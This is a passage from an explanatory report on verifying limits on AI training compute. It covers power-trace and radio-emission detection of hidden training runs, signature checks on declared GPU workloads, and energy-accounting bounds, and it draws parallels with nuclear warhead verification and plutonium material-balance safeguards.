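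If each five-minute window had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest site would have about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this by combining successive windows. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows from the permitted case and calculate p, roughly the share of simulated windows that score at least as high. They convert each p into a factor, 1 ÷ (2√p), and the alarm sounds when the product of all the factors exceeds 1,000. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 has a factor of about 35, so two of them are enough to trigger the alarm. A typical permitted window, with p = 0.5, has a factor of about 0.7, which lowers the product. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this rule produced three false alarms.

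Researchers in all three detection studies found training harder to detect when they disguised it. In the hardest cases, they detected it in fewer than half of the recordings, though most disguises slowed the training or made it need more computing.

### A rhythm is not proof of training

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated five loads that had a rhythm similar to training but did not train a model. One was a power controller that kept raising and lowering a chip's power, and another was a serving job whose requests arrived in regular waves. All three classifiers they tried labelled each of these loads as training at least 97 per cent of the time.

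Some honest serving could have the same effect. Processing a large batch of documents overnight could produce a regular cycle, and so could setting aside a group of chips for reading prompts. A site may also be allowed to run small training jobs. Their rhythm would look much like that of a prohibited run, and it does not show how many operations a job performs. Reference recordings of the site's permitted work might resolve some of these cases.

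The simulation's model of serving is less well supported than its model of training. The training model follows published measurements, in which computing fills 55 to 80 per cent of each step and power then drops by about 30 per cent. A 30 per cent drop is cautious compared with the 80 per cent drop in Jensen and colleagues' example. Kimpson and colleagues built the serving model from descriptions of how serving software schedules requests, and did not check it against recorded power. They made serving fluctuate strongly so that the test would be hard, but the tracker is less likely to err on strong random fluctuations than on a regular rhythm.

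On a single A100 drawing about 370 W, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only a few watts. One chip is a poor substitute for many because it does not have to wait for others. A planned follow-up would repeat the work with real training on many chips and an external meter.

Koopmanschap and Barten concluded in July 2026 that a site of about 10 MW has no distinctive power signature from outside, but they mainly considered the size of the load. A fast meter could add useful information if real sites behave like the simulated ones. An outsider has few other signals, because the data that chips exchange after each training step stays on the site's internal network.

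### Protecting the grid can remove the signal

The power swings that would help a verifier are a problem for electricity companies. Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, write that synchronised training can make a site's power swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts. Generators cannot adjust their output quickly enough to match these swings. Jensen and colleagues write that a quick gas turbine can change its output by at most 10 to 20 MW a minute, and Nvidia says that generation can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

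Regular swings can also cause resonance, in which small, well-timed pushes build into large oscillations. Long transmission lines have natural frequencies below 1 Hz, and nearby generators can oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5 Hz. In January 2019 a faulty generating unit in Florida set off oscillations that ended only when its operators took it out of service. The disturbance driving them was about 200 MW, and Choukse and colleagues warn that large training jobs could produce much larger ones.

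Electricity companies therefore limit how quickly a customer's power draw can change and how much it can fluctuate at certain frequencies. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 Hz as an example of a restricted range, which includes the whole band in which Kimpson and colleagues search for training. A data centre that meets a strict limit has to suppress much of the signal a verifier would want.

One way to smooth a data centre's power draw is to give the chips extra work whenever their power would otherwise drop. Ardestani and colleagues tested this at a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, using a small program that runs meaningless calculations alongside the training job. The program can raise a chip's power draw by nearly 800 W and backs off when the real job needs the hardware. It slowed the job by less than 3 per cent, and the training pulses disappeared from the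 power trace of a region-scale cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports that the company has used a similar method on real training jobs.

Nvidia has also built smoothing into the GB200. An operator can set a minimum power of up to 90 per cent of the chip's rating. When Choukse and colleagues simulated that setting on a recorded training job, it raised energy use by 10.5 per cent. Both methods also make an energy reading harder to interpret, because some of the electricity goes into activity other than training. Oracle gives the built-in feature a service life of one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with the five years a chip typically lasts, but say that real use will show how durable it is.

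Batteries and capacitors can smooth the load without this waste. They charge while the chips communicate and discharge while the chips compute. Jensen and colleagues built a 10 kW prototype for a rack. It turned an 80 per cent drop in power into a gradual decline lasting 30 seconds or more. Nvidia's newer GB300 racks combine stored energy with power caps and extra work, as the company explains in *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. For sites that run several jobs, *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes starting the jobs a few seconds apart so that their power swings partly cancel.

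A smooth power reading could come from a site serving models to users or from a training site that smooths its power draw to protect the grid. The verifier cannot treat the smoothing itself as suspicious, because the electricity company may have required it.

Partial smoothing may leave enough of the rhythm to detect. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, a power supply that removed half of the swing near the rhythm's frequency lowered the detection rate by at most 2 percentage points. When the supply removed 90 to 100 per cent of the swing at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, the rate fell to between 45 and 63 per cent. The simulation did not include a battery large enough to flatten the load completely. Ardestani and colleagues, who were trying to protect the grid, did not test whether the rhythm could still be detected in Meta's smoothed power.

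If a battery smooths the load, the verifier can place a meter between the battery and the chips, where the load still swings. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But if the battery is inside a rack, the verifier needs access to the rack. If extra calculations smooth the load instead, moving the meter does not help, because the calculations change the power that the chips themselves draw. A fast probe on a chip might distinguish the extra calculations from training, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test this.

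### Magnetic fields and radio waves

The currents in a chip also produce magnetic fields and radio waves. Security researchers have studied these emissions mainly as a way to steal information about models. Maia, Xiao and colleagues showed in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022) that the magnetic field around a graphics chip's power cable reveals the structure of the network the chip is running. They used a cheap sensor to identify the network's layers one after another, estimated each layer's settings, and then adjusted the estimates to make neighbouring layers compatible.

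Newer studies have measured emissions from farther away. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recovered the complete structure of networks from radio emissions several metres away, even through walls. *Kraken* (Horváth, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parameter values. It found signals related to them with an antenna 25 cm from a graphics chip and 100 cm away behind glass, but could recover parameters only with a probe very close to the chip.

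An analyst can work out the number of parameters (N) from a model's structure but not the number of training tokens (D), and the formula for training operations, 6 × N × D, requires both. Training the same 70-billion-parameter model takes 4.2 × 10²³ operations on one trillion tokens and 6.3 × 10²⁴ on 15 trillion. To count the operations from radio signals, a verifier would have to monitor the whole run and know how many chips it used.

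Horváth and colleagues found that their chip radiated much more strongly at its memory frequency than at its processor clock frequency. The stronger signal is not the most useful one, because memory traffic is only loosely related to the number of operations, and adding memory activity did not improve the linear estimates in the V100 experiment. The weak clock signal may also be an obstacle to Kimpson and colleagues' idea of reading a chip's clock speed with an antenna.

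Nobody appears to have published a measurement of training compute from radio emissions outside a building. Measuring from the fence would be much harder than from the next room. At 100 metres, a radio signal in open air is 400 times weaker than at five metres, and it would be mixed with signals from thousands of similar chips.

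## Do declarations and reference recordings make the inference reliable?

Many different jobs can produce the same power reading. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with neutron counts, and they rarely start from the count alone. The operator declares what is in a container, and the inspector checks whether the measurement matches the declaration.

An AI verifier could work the same way. The operator would declare the jobs its chips run, the verifier would record the emissions while the chips ran those jobs, and later readings would have to match the recordings. The verifier would not need to know what every possible training run looks like, but would need to be sure that the chips were doing only the declared work during the recordings.

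### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Arms-control researchers have worked on this kind of comparison since the 1980s. They need to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without letting the inspector learn how it is built. Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly avoided this problem by inferring the number of warheads from the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them (Yan and Glaser, 2015, *Nuclear Warhead Verification*). A treaty that limited the total number of warheads would require inspectors to check individual ones.

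Yan and Glaser's conference paper *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* compares two methods. In the attribute method, the two sides agree on properties that any warhead should have and test for them. A Russian system, developed with American support, used a neutron multiplicity counter and a gamma-ray spectrometer to test whether an object contained plutonium, whether it contained more than 2 kg, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1.

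An attribute test doesn't identify the type of warhead, and an object that is not a warhead can pass. A 3 kg lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass all three of those tests.

In the template method, the inspector measures the radiation pattern of a reference warhead and checks whether other objects give the same pattern, without having to work out a mass from it. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System uses only 16 numbers, each for one band of gamma-ray energies. It grew out of a system that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium components in containers. An Oak Ridge system that measures both neutrons and gamma rays correctly distinguished 16 types of weapon and component in a blind test.

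Yan and Glaser report broad agreement that templates suit a treaty covering many items of the same type and are harder to cheat than attributes. They consider attributes more suitable for items of different types with similar features.

### Proving that the template is genuine

A template comparison shows only that two objects are alike. If the reference warhead is a fake, every matching fake will pass. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) acknowledges that every template method has this weakness. It leaves the problem open because a full solution would require classified knowledge of how a country has stored and moved its warheads.

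Inspectors could choose the reference themselves. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking a random warhead from a deployed missile during a surprise visit. That warhead is probably real, because a country that puts fakes on its missiles weakens its own deterrent. The inspectors then have to track the reference between visits so that nobody can swap it. Sandia National Laboratories (2015), reviewing one template proposal, warned that this would add significant constraints to the procedure.

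An AI verifier could similarly make unannounced recordings of chips that are serving paying customers, since the operator has a commercial reason to run the real service on those chips. But unlike a warhead on a missile, which is either real or fake, a chip can alternate between serving customers and training a model, so the recordings might also include training.

### Information barriers

The radiation from a warhead reveals information about its design, so no state would let inspectors keep the raw measurements. The usual solution is an information barrier, a sealed system that processes the secret data and displays only "yes" or "no". In August 2000 at Los Alamos, American experts showed Russian officials one that tested six attributes of plutonium.

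Both sides have to trust the box. The warhead's owner worries that it might leak secrets through an unnoticed route, and the inspector worries that the owner has built in a trapdoor that lets fakes pass. In a later system, American designers tried to reduce this distrust by using commercial parts bought blind and selected at random. Yan and Glaser still consider the problem a serious obstacle.

Researchers at Princeton proposed avoiding the secret measurement. The inspector would send neutrons through the warhead to detectors that the owner had preset to cancel the pattern from a genuine one. A genuine warhead would give a blank result, and a fake would leave visible differences. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) points out that nobody has to protect the secret pattern afterwards, because the detectors never record it. *Warhead Verification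 with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a related method, already demonstrated, that physically encrypts the measurement with a foil.

### A signature check on an AI chip

Scher and Thiergart proposed an AI counterpart to the template. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chips were running a permitted job, and use sensors to record signals such as power draw and network traffic. Afterwards they would need only the sensors, until the operator introduced a new type of job. Scher and Thiergart expect the subject of a customer's question to make little difference to the signals, so inspectors could watch a model answer questions about sport and never see the ones about national security.

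Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia H200. Kimpson found no earlier test that used sensors outside the chip. A Rogowski coil on the chip's power cable collected 23.4 hours of data at about 200,000 readings a second. The chip ran a language model with 168 million parameters, and the declared work was reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle. Kimpson also recorded ordinary training, non-AI jobs and training disguised in five ways.

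Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each one with 25 numbers that measure how the current fluctuates, but not how large it is. Kimpson trained the detector only on windows of declared work. The detector repeatedly splits the data at random values until each window stands alone. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate, so they score higher. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that only 5 per cent of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work.

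The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the training windows, including the disguised ones, although it was built without any examples of training. On the test day it wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of reply-generation windows and 0.1 per cent of idle windows.

Kimpson then ran the detector continuously, with a new window starting every second. An alarm began when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. The test recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training alternating with serving, each lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

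It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was serving for only about half an hour of that time and idle for the rest, so the data can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about six an hour during serving.

A classifier that Kimpson trained on examples of both permitted and prohibited work did nearly as well on the same chip. The signature check doesn't need examples of prohibited work, but its alarms show only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during ordinary non-AI computing.

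### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on two sets of reference recordings. One teaches the detector what declared work looks like, and the other sets the alarm threshold. Kimpson left declared work out of these sets to see what would happen:

| Work used to teach the detector | Work used to set the threshold | Result for the 188 hidden episodes | Result for declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
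| Prompts, replies and idle time | Replies and idle time | All detected | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Replies only | Replies only | Alarm already on when 164 began | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Replies only | Replies and idle time | All missed | No false alarms |

Kimpson calls the failure in the middle row loud. The monitor is useless, but it raises alarms constantly, so the verifier can tell that something is wrong with the reference. The failure in the bottom row is silent. A detector trained only on replies scores idle time as anomalous, so including idle time in the other set raises the threshold until training no longer exceeds it. The monitor then raises no alarm, and the verifier may conclude that the operator is honest.

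An honest mistake in choosing the recordings can therefore make the monitor miss hidden training. An operator can also cause this deliberately by training a model while the verifier records what is supposed to be declared work, much as a state could present a fake warhead as the template. In Kimpson's tests, even a small proportion of training in the reference recordings could be enough to hide later training, and it caused no extra alarms on declared work.

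Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings under conditions that prevent the operator from training. Verifiers should also test the monitor regularly with known training work. In such a test, the working monitor flagged every window, while the silent one flagged 0.17 per cent. A partly corrupted monitor could still pass, however, by catching obvious training while missing training that looks more like the declared work.

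The verifier also needs recordings from several days, because the signal from the same work can change slightly from one day to another. When Kimpson used about four minutes of a single run as the reference, 29 per cent of reply-generation windows from the same work on other days were flagged, compared with 11 per cent of those from the rest of that run.

Even with a good reference, the margin was small. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlapped only in the first window of each reply-generation run. A more varied set of declared jobs might remove that overlap.

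The experiment was also much simpler than a real inspection. It used one chip and a model more than 2,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. The operator declared only three kinds of work and did not adapt its disguises to the detector. Kimpson left out the disguise that had most reduced detection in earlier studies. The results show that a signature check can work when the verifier has a complete and honest reference, but they do not yet show that it would work against a determined state.

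### How much work can hide behind an accurate declaration?

The signature check ignores how much energy a chip uses. In their A100 experiments, Kimpson and colleagues studied the complementary question of how much hidden computing an energy reading could miss. They assumed that the verifier has a perfect meter, and has confirmed that the declared work really ran in the declared number format. The chip's total energy is then:

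E = (r_d × C_d) + (r_h × C_h) + E₀

- C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations
- r_d and r_h are the average energies that each kind of operation takes
- E₀ is the energy used by everything else, which the researchers call overhead

The verifier knows E and C_d. They can raise an alarm only if E is higher than an honest operator could have reached with the declared work. A cheating operator therefore has the most room if the declared work uses as little energy as possible while the verifier has to allow for it using as much as possible. The largest number of hidden operations is:

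C_h ≤ [(highest r_d − lowest r_d) × C_d + (highest E₀ − lowest E₀)] ÷ lowest r_h

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The actual limit is the lower of these two.

In the worst case for the verifier, the declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's 16-bit capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. Each operation can take between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the declared work could draw from 144 to 287 W. That 143 W range, plus 41 W of uncertainty about the overhead, leaves 184 W that could power hidden work. The hidden operations that use the least energy take about 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 W is enough for 361 trillion of them a second.

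That is 1.16 times the chip's peak 16-bit rate. The hidden work can exceed that rate because it uses 8-bit arithmetic, which runs up to twice as fast. The free 58 per cent of the time allows about 362 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the time and energy limits give the same answer. If the declared work took up more of the chip, less time would be free, and if it took up less, less energy would be unexplained.

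This is a cautious upper bound. It combines the best conditions for the cheater, which may not be achievable together, and the hidden operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which computes nothing useful. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 per cent of the chip's 16-bit capacity without exceeding the energy limit. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 times that capacity. Even the lower figure is far too high for a verifier who wants to rule out a large secret training run.

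### Why re-running the declared work helps

Most of the unexplained energy in that example comes from not knowing how much energy each declared operation should take. The verifier can find out by running the same job, with the same data, on a similar chip and measuring the energy it uses. The operator can then no longer pass off a low-energy job as a high-energy one.

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the re-run gives the energy per operation to within 0.05 picojoules. The worst case now occurs when declared work fills 83 per cent of the chip's capacity, or 259 trillion operations a second. The uncertainty about the power used for that work falls to 13 W. Overhead adds another 41 W of uncertainty, for a total of 54 W. That is enough power for 106 trillion hidden operations a second, or 34 per cent of the chip's capacity.

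Further assumptions reduce the bound again. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most work that could be hidden, relative to 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|
| Energy use, declared operations and their number format | 1.16 |
| Energy per declared operation, from re-running the work | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two tested language-model set-ups | 0.071 |
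| The chip was active throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The largest improvements depend on conditions that a verifier can't yet meet. The verifier has to know the clock speed the operator's chip ran at, which affects the energy per operation. Without that information, re-running the work lowers the bound only to about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say no method for checking the clock speed is ready for use.

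The error of 0.05 picojoules is also an assumption. It is plausible for two chips of the same model. If the verifier had to use another manufacturer's chip and the error rose to 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be about 0.54.

The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the hidden work, not a better measurement. Real language-model calculations on real text took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation in the two set-ups tested, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. This is a reasonable guide to the energy useful work needs, but another model or method might use less. If the verifier assumed only that the hidden work used 16-bit arithmetic, as large training runs often do, the bound after re-running would be 0.23.

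Re-running a computing job provides a reference measurement, as standards of known mass do for plutonium. But a laboratory measures its standard and the can holding an unknown amount of plutonium in the same counter, while an AI verifier would re-run the job on another chip, with different cooling and perhaps a different clock speed.

### Sites with thousands of workloads

Kimpson's results suggest that every kind of declared work needs its own reference recordings. When the reference did not include prompt reading, an ordinary part of serving, the detector flagged every window of it. A commercial data centre may run thousands of different jobs and change them every week. Customers bring their own models, and engineers update the software to make it faster.

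The recording time would be manageable. Kimpson's reference for reply generation used three recordings of about 14 minutes each. At that rate, 1,000 workloads would need about 700 hours of recordings, which a site with many chips could make in parallel. Trusted inspectors would have to do most of the work, because they would need to examine the code for each workload, watch the recording and return whenever the workload changed.

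The list of reference recordings may be shorter than it seems. Scher and Thiergart expect a large share of AI chips to serve a small number of popular models, and think recordings of those models could cover most serving. One detector can also handle several kinds of work, as Kimpson's did. But nobody knows how broad a category of work can be before its recordings stop being useful. Scher and Thiergart leave open, for example, whether the same model would give similar signals on 16 chips and on 128.

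Kimpson replies that an agreement can require the operator to declare every workload. Suspicious behaviour is hard to spot when the operator may run anything. If the agreement permits only declared work, any undeclared work counts as an anomaly, and the verifier doesn't have to prove that it was training. The operator then has a reason to keep the list of declared workloads short.

This rule clarifies the verifier's legal position but does not make the signals easier to distinguish. A longer list of permitted jobs gives a hidden job more patterns to resemble. The rule might suit a few large sites that serve a handful of models under a treaty, but it would be much harder to impose on a cloud company that rents chips to thousands of customers.

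A complete set of recordings also can't show what the operator does with the chips' output. An operator that declared its chips were serving a model could use them to generate attempts for reinforcement learning at another site, and the signal might still match the reference.

Re-running also has a problem with scale, because Kimpson and colleagues have calculated their bound only for one chip, not for a whole building.

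### What an information barrier for AI would have to do

The recordings that reveal hidden training could also reveal trade secrets. Maia and colleagues worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field produced by the current in a chip's power cable. A verifier with a fast probe and months of recordings could learn a great deal about how a company builds its models. Re-running is even more intrusive, because the verifier's computers need the operator's code, model and data.

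An information barrier for the signature check would have to keep the raw signal and the reference recordings inside a sealed device. The device would compare them and report only whether the chip's behaviour matched the declaration. It would also have to let the verifier run known training as a test, since otherwise the verifier could not tell a silent failure from compliance.

Some of the procedures already exist in nuclear safeguards. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could read the sensors' logs on site, under the operator's supervision, so the sensors would not need to transmit anything. The operator could also take apart a random sample of the sensors to check for hidden functions.

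Re-running would require a computer that neither side could secretly control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching secure devices to AI chips. These devices could, for example, test a model while revealing only the final result to each side. Developers have built a prototype of such a test using the security features of existing chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current hardware could withstand a well-resourced state, and note that Nvidia did not design its version to resist advanced physical attacks.

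The Princeton method of cancelling the secret pattern works because a genuine warhead gives nearly the same pattern each time. It would be hard to copy for AI because a chip's power draw changes with every batch of requests. A barrier for AI would have to make a statistical comparison inside the box, using software that both sides trust.

Cryptography may offer another way to verify a declaration. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies how someone could check a claim about confidential data without learning anything beyond the claim itself. Such a proof would cover only the data and computation the operator included in it, so the verifier would still need a physical measurement or other evidence to establish that the chip had not also done undeclared work.

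Even yes-or-no answers can reveal information if there are enough of them. A monitor that reported every second would show when the operator changed its software, tried a new model or had a fault. The two sides could agree on less frequent reports, but the verifier would then wait longer to learn of a violation. A warhead inspection needs only one answer per warhead, but monitoring a data centre would need a continuing series of answers, and new reference recordings whenever its work changed.

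## Can a prohibited run fit inside the measurement error?

A declaration and a measurement never match exactly, even when the operator is honest. If the normal error is larger than the amount a cheat needs, the cheat can take that amount and the verifier may attribute the discrepancy to the instruments. At the largest plutonium plants, the error is about ten times the amount needed for a bomb. At a one-gigawatt data centre, 1 per cent of a year's electricity would power a training run at California's threshold.

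### Material unaccounted for

Inspectors at a reprocessing plant cannot simply count items, because the plutonium arrives inside spent fuel rods and leaves as powder, solution or waste. They check a balance instead, which the safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) defines as:

MUF = (starting inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. The part in brackets is how much plutonium should be in the plant according to its records. The ending inventory is how much the staff find when they measure everything, usually once a year. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg and sends out 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the staff find only 560 kg, the MUF is 40 kg.

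The MUF should be zero at a site that stores only sealed items, but inspectors expect some MUF at a plant that processes powders and liquids, because every term in the balance has a measurement error. They combine these errors into a standard deviation, σ_MUF. If nobody has diverted material, about two-thirds of balances should have a MUF within one standard deviation of zero, and about 95 per cent within two.

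The glossary calls one way of exploiting this error "diversion into MUF". The operator removes some plutonium and lets the loss appear in the balance, hoping inspectors will attribute it to measurement error. The operator does not have to falsify any records, so inspectors who remeasure the remaining containers will find the recorded amounts. An operator can also make a suspicious MUF smaller by overstating how much plutonium went into waste, if nobody checks the waste.

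### The error at a large reprocessing plant

The IAEA expects a standard deviation of 1 per cent in a plutonium reprocessing plant's material balance, a figure based on operating experience in the 1970s. For a plant handling 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan is roughly that size, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Japan's electricity companies expect it to separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, according to a text republished by SRS Watch (2023). The standard deviation would then be 66 kg, which is still more than eight significant quantities.

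The loss an inspector can reliably detect is larger than one standard deviation. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the inspector accepts false alarms in 5 per cent of honest balances. An honest MUF exceeds 1.645σ 5 per cent of the time, so the inspector sets the alarm there. If the operator removes some plutonium, the whole curve shifts up by that amount. For the alarm to sound 95 per cent of the time, the centre of the shifted curve has to be another 1.645σ above the alarm level:

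smallest loss detected 95% of the time = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

With a standard deviation of 80 kg, the alarm level is 132 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss is 263 kg. Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in 1990 that this minimum would be 246 kg at Rokkasho, or more than 30 significant quantities. Lyman revisited Miller's argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) and found that the expected error was still 1 per cent. The 2022 glossary also gives 1 per cent.

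Smaller losses may also trigger the alarm, but usually don't. Removing 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 to about 6 per cent, and removing 80 kg would raise it to 26 per cent. The IAEA generally prefers a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, which raises the smallest reliably detectable loss to about 4σ, or 318 kg.

### The IAEA's reply

The IAEA supplements the annual balance with cameras and seals on the routes by which plutonium could leave, so an operator has to get past them as well as hide the loss in the accounts. The Japanese government made this point about its own plants, according to CNIC's *Data*, a review of Japan's 2004 plutonium inventory by a group critical of nuclear power. CNIC replied that the balance remains the core of safeguards, and that a MUF below one significant quantity each year can still add up to more than one over several years.

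Inspectors also close balances more often, which is called near-real-time accountancy. An 8-tonne plant handles about 154 kg of plutonium in a week, and a 1 per cent error on that is 1.5 kg. If there were no other errors, inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 5 kg in a single week. Miller calculated that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden removal of one significant quantity.

However, a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week. Operators therefore have to estimate how much plutonium is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, which adds another error. An operator can also remove plutonium slowly. Taking 8 kg over a year requires about 150 g a week, a tenth of the weekly standard deviation.

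If the errors in the weekly balances are independent, adding up the balances would reduce the standard deviation for the year to about 11 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss to 37 kg. But if the same calibration error affects every balance, the errors add up in full and the standard deviation is 80 kg again.

Japan's experience supports the case for extra measures. *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014), a paper for an IAEA symposium, says that standard accountancy was not enough to detect diversion in time at four large plutonium facilities on one Japanese site. The IAEA introduced near-real-time accountancy at a fuel-fabrication plant there in 1999 and at the Tokai reprocessing plant in 2000. A 2010 report from PNNL, a US government laboratory, describes other measures at Tokai, including monitoring the solutions in the tanks. According to the report, a 1987 improvement plan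 found that the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough.

An accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, tested how quickly accountancy detects a real loss. A broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. Lyman recounts that nobody noticed the growing loss for eight months, although the operator and European inspectors had described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. The plant's safeguards staff found the first sign of the problem in March 2005, before any safety instrument did. Accountancy eventually worked, but far too slowly to meet the IAEA's goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month.

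Lyman wrote in 2005 that no report he had seen on Rokkasho's safeguards claimed they could meet the IAEA's detection goals. The team that designed the safeguards considered full cooperation from the operator and the state the most important factor in their success. A verifier can't count on that cooperation from a state that is trying to cheat.

### One per cent of a gigawatt

The data-centre equivalent of MUF is the electricity that the declared work does not explain. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh. Assuming H100 chips, 16-bit arithmetic, an overhead factor of 1.2 and 40 per cent utilisation, the earlier energy conversion gives 9.9 × 10²⁷ operations. One per cent of that is 9.9 × 10²⁵, just under the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ and about ten times the European one.

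A hidden run of that size would use 88 GWh, as much as a 10 MW data centre running all year. It would occupy about 7,900 of the site's 794,000 chips. An inspector who walked through the building might notice that nearly 1,000 servers were not doing their declared job, even if the electricity accounts looked normal. The operator could avoid having servers set aside for the hidden run by giving it a small share of every chip's time.

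The detection formula is the same as for plutonium. If the verifier's estimate of the site's operations has a standard deviation of 1 per cent, a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations shifts it by one standard deviation. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of detection is 26 per cent. The verifier could reliably detect only runs above 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations. To reliably detect a run of 10²⁶ operations, the verifier would have to reduce the standard deviation to 0.3 per cent.

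The next table shows how the required accuracy changes with the chip and an agreement's limit. It assumes one gigawatt for a year, 40 per cent utilisation and a hidden run that gets as many operations per joule as the declared work. The last three columns give the largest standard deviation that allows 95 per cent detection with 5 per cent false alarms.

| Chip and format | 1% of the year's operations | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁶ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
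|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| GB300, 8-bit | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 8.8 × 10²⁶ | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

A 1 per cent error would be small enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations at the H100 site, but not at a Rubin site. Newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity, so a run at a fixed limit uses a smaller share of the site's electricity.

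Building more data centres has a similar effect. An operator with ten one-gigawatt H100 sites could spread a run of 10²⁶ operations across them, using only 0.1 per cent of each site's electricity. If the errors at the sites were independent, the standard deviation of the combined total would be about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the verifier used the same wrong figure for energy per operation at every site, the standard deviation would be 10²⁷ operations. As total capacity grows, an agreement therefore needs either smaller percentage errors or a higher limit.

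More frequent balances would help detect a run that an operator wanted to finish quickly. A run of 10²⁶ operations completed in a month at the one-gigawatt H100 site would take up about 12 per cent of that month's operations and stand out against a 1 per cent error. If the operator spread the same run evenly over a year, it would take up only about 1 per cent of each month's operations. The operator would have to wait longer for the model, and that delay may matter more in a race between AI developers than in a slow diversion of plutonium.

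No experiment has shown that a verifier could get the error down to 1 per cent at a whole site. In the A100 measurements, Kimpson and colleagues could rule out hidden work only above 5.9 per cent of the chip's 16-bit capacity, even with every favourable assumption. Uncertainty about the chip's overhead power accounted for about 70 per cent of that limit. They calculate that a trusted sensor measuring the overhead directly would lower the limit to 3.0 per cent. The one-gigawatt H100 site has a peak capacity of 2.5 × 10²⁸ operations a year. If the same percentages applied there, 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations a year could be hidden without the sensor and 7.4 × 10²⁶ with it.

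Those percentages are worst-case bounds, not standard deviations. Measuring for longer would not shrink them, because they come from choices the operator can make, such as which data to process in the declared work.

### False alarms across 100,000 chips

A verifier could try to avoid the balance altogether by putting a monitor on every chip, but the number of false alarms would be a problem. Kimpson's signature check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Limiting the whole site to one a day would require each chip to average no more than about one every 274 years.

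A verifier can reduce the problem by looking at many chips together. By Kimpson's upper estimate, an idle chip would be in false alarm about 0.1 per cent of the time. If false alarms were independent, about 100 of 100,000 idle chips would be in alarm at any moment, so a hidden run on 7,900 chips would stand out. But a software update could cause false alarms on thousands of chips at once, and the verifier would have to rule that out before suspecting training.

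Even a monitor that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms if cheating is rare enough. The share of alarms that are true is:

share of true alarms = d × c ÷ [d × c + f × (1 − c)]

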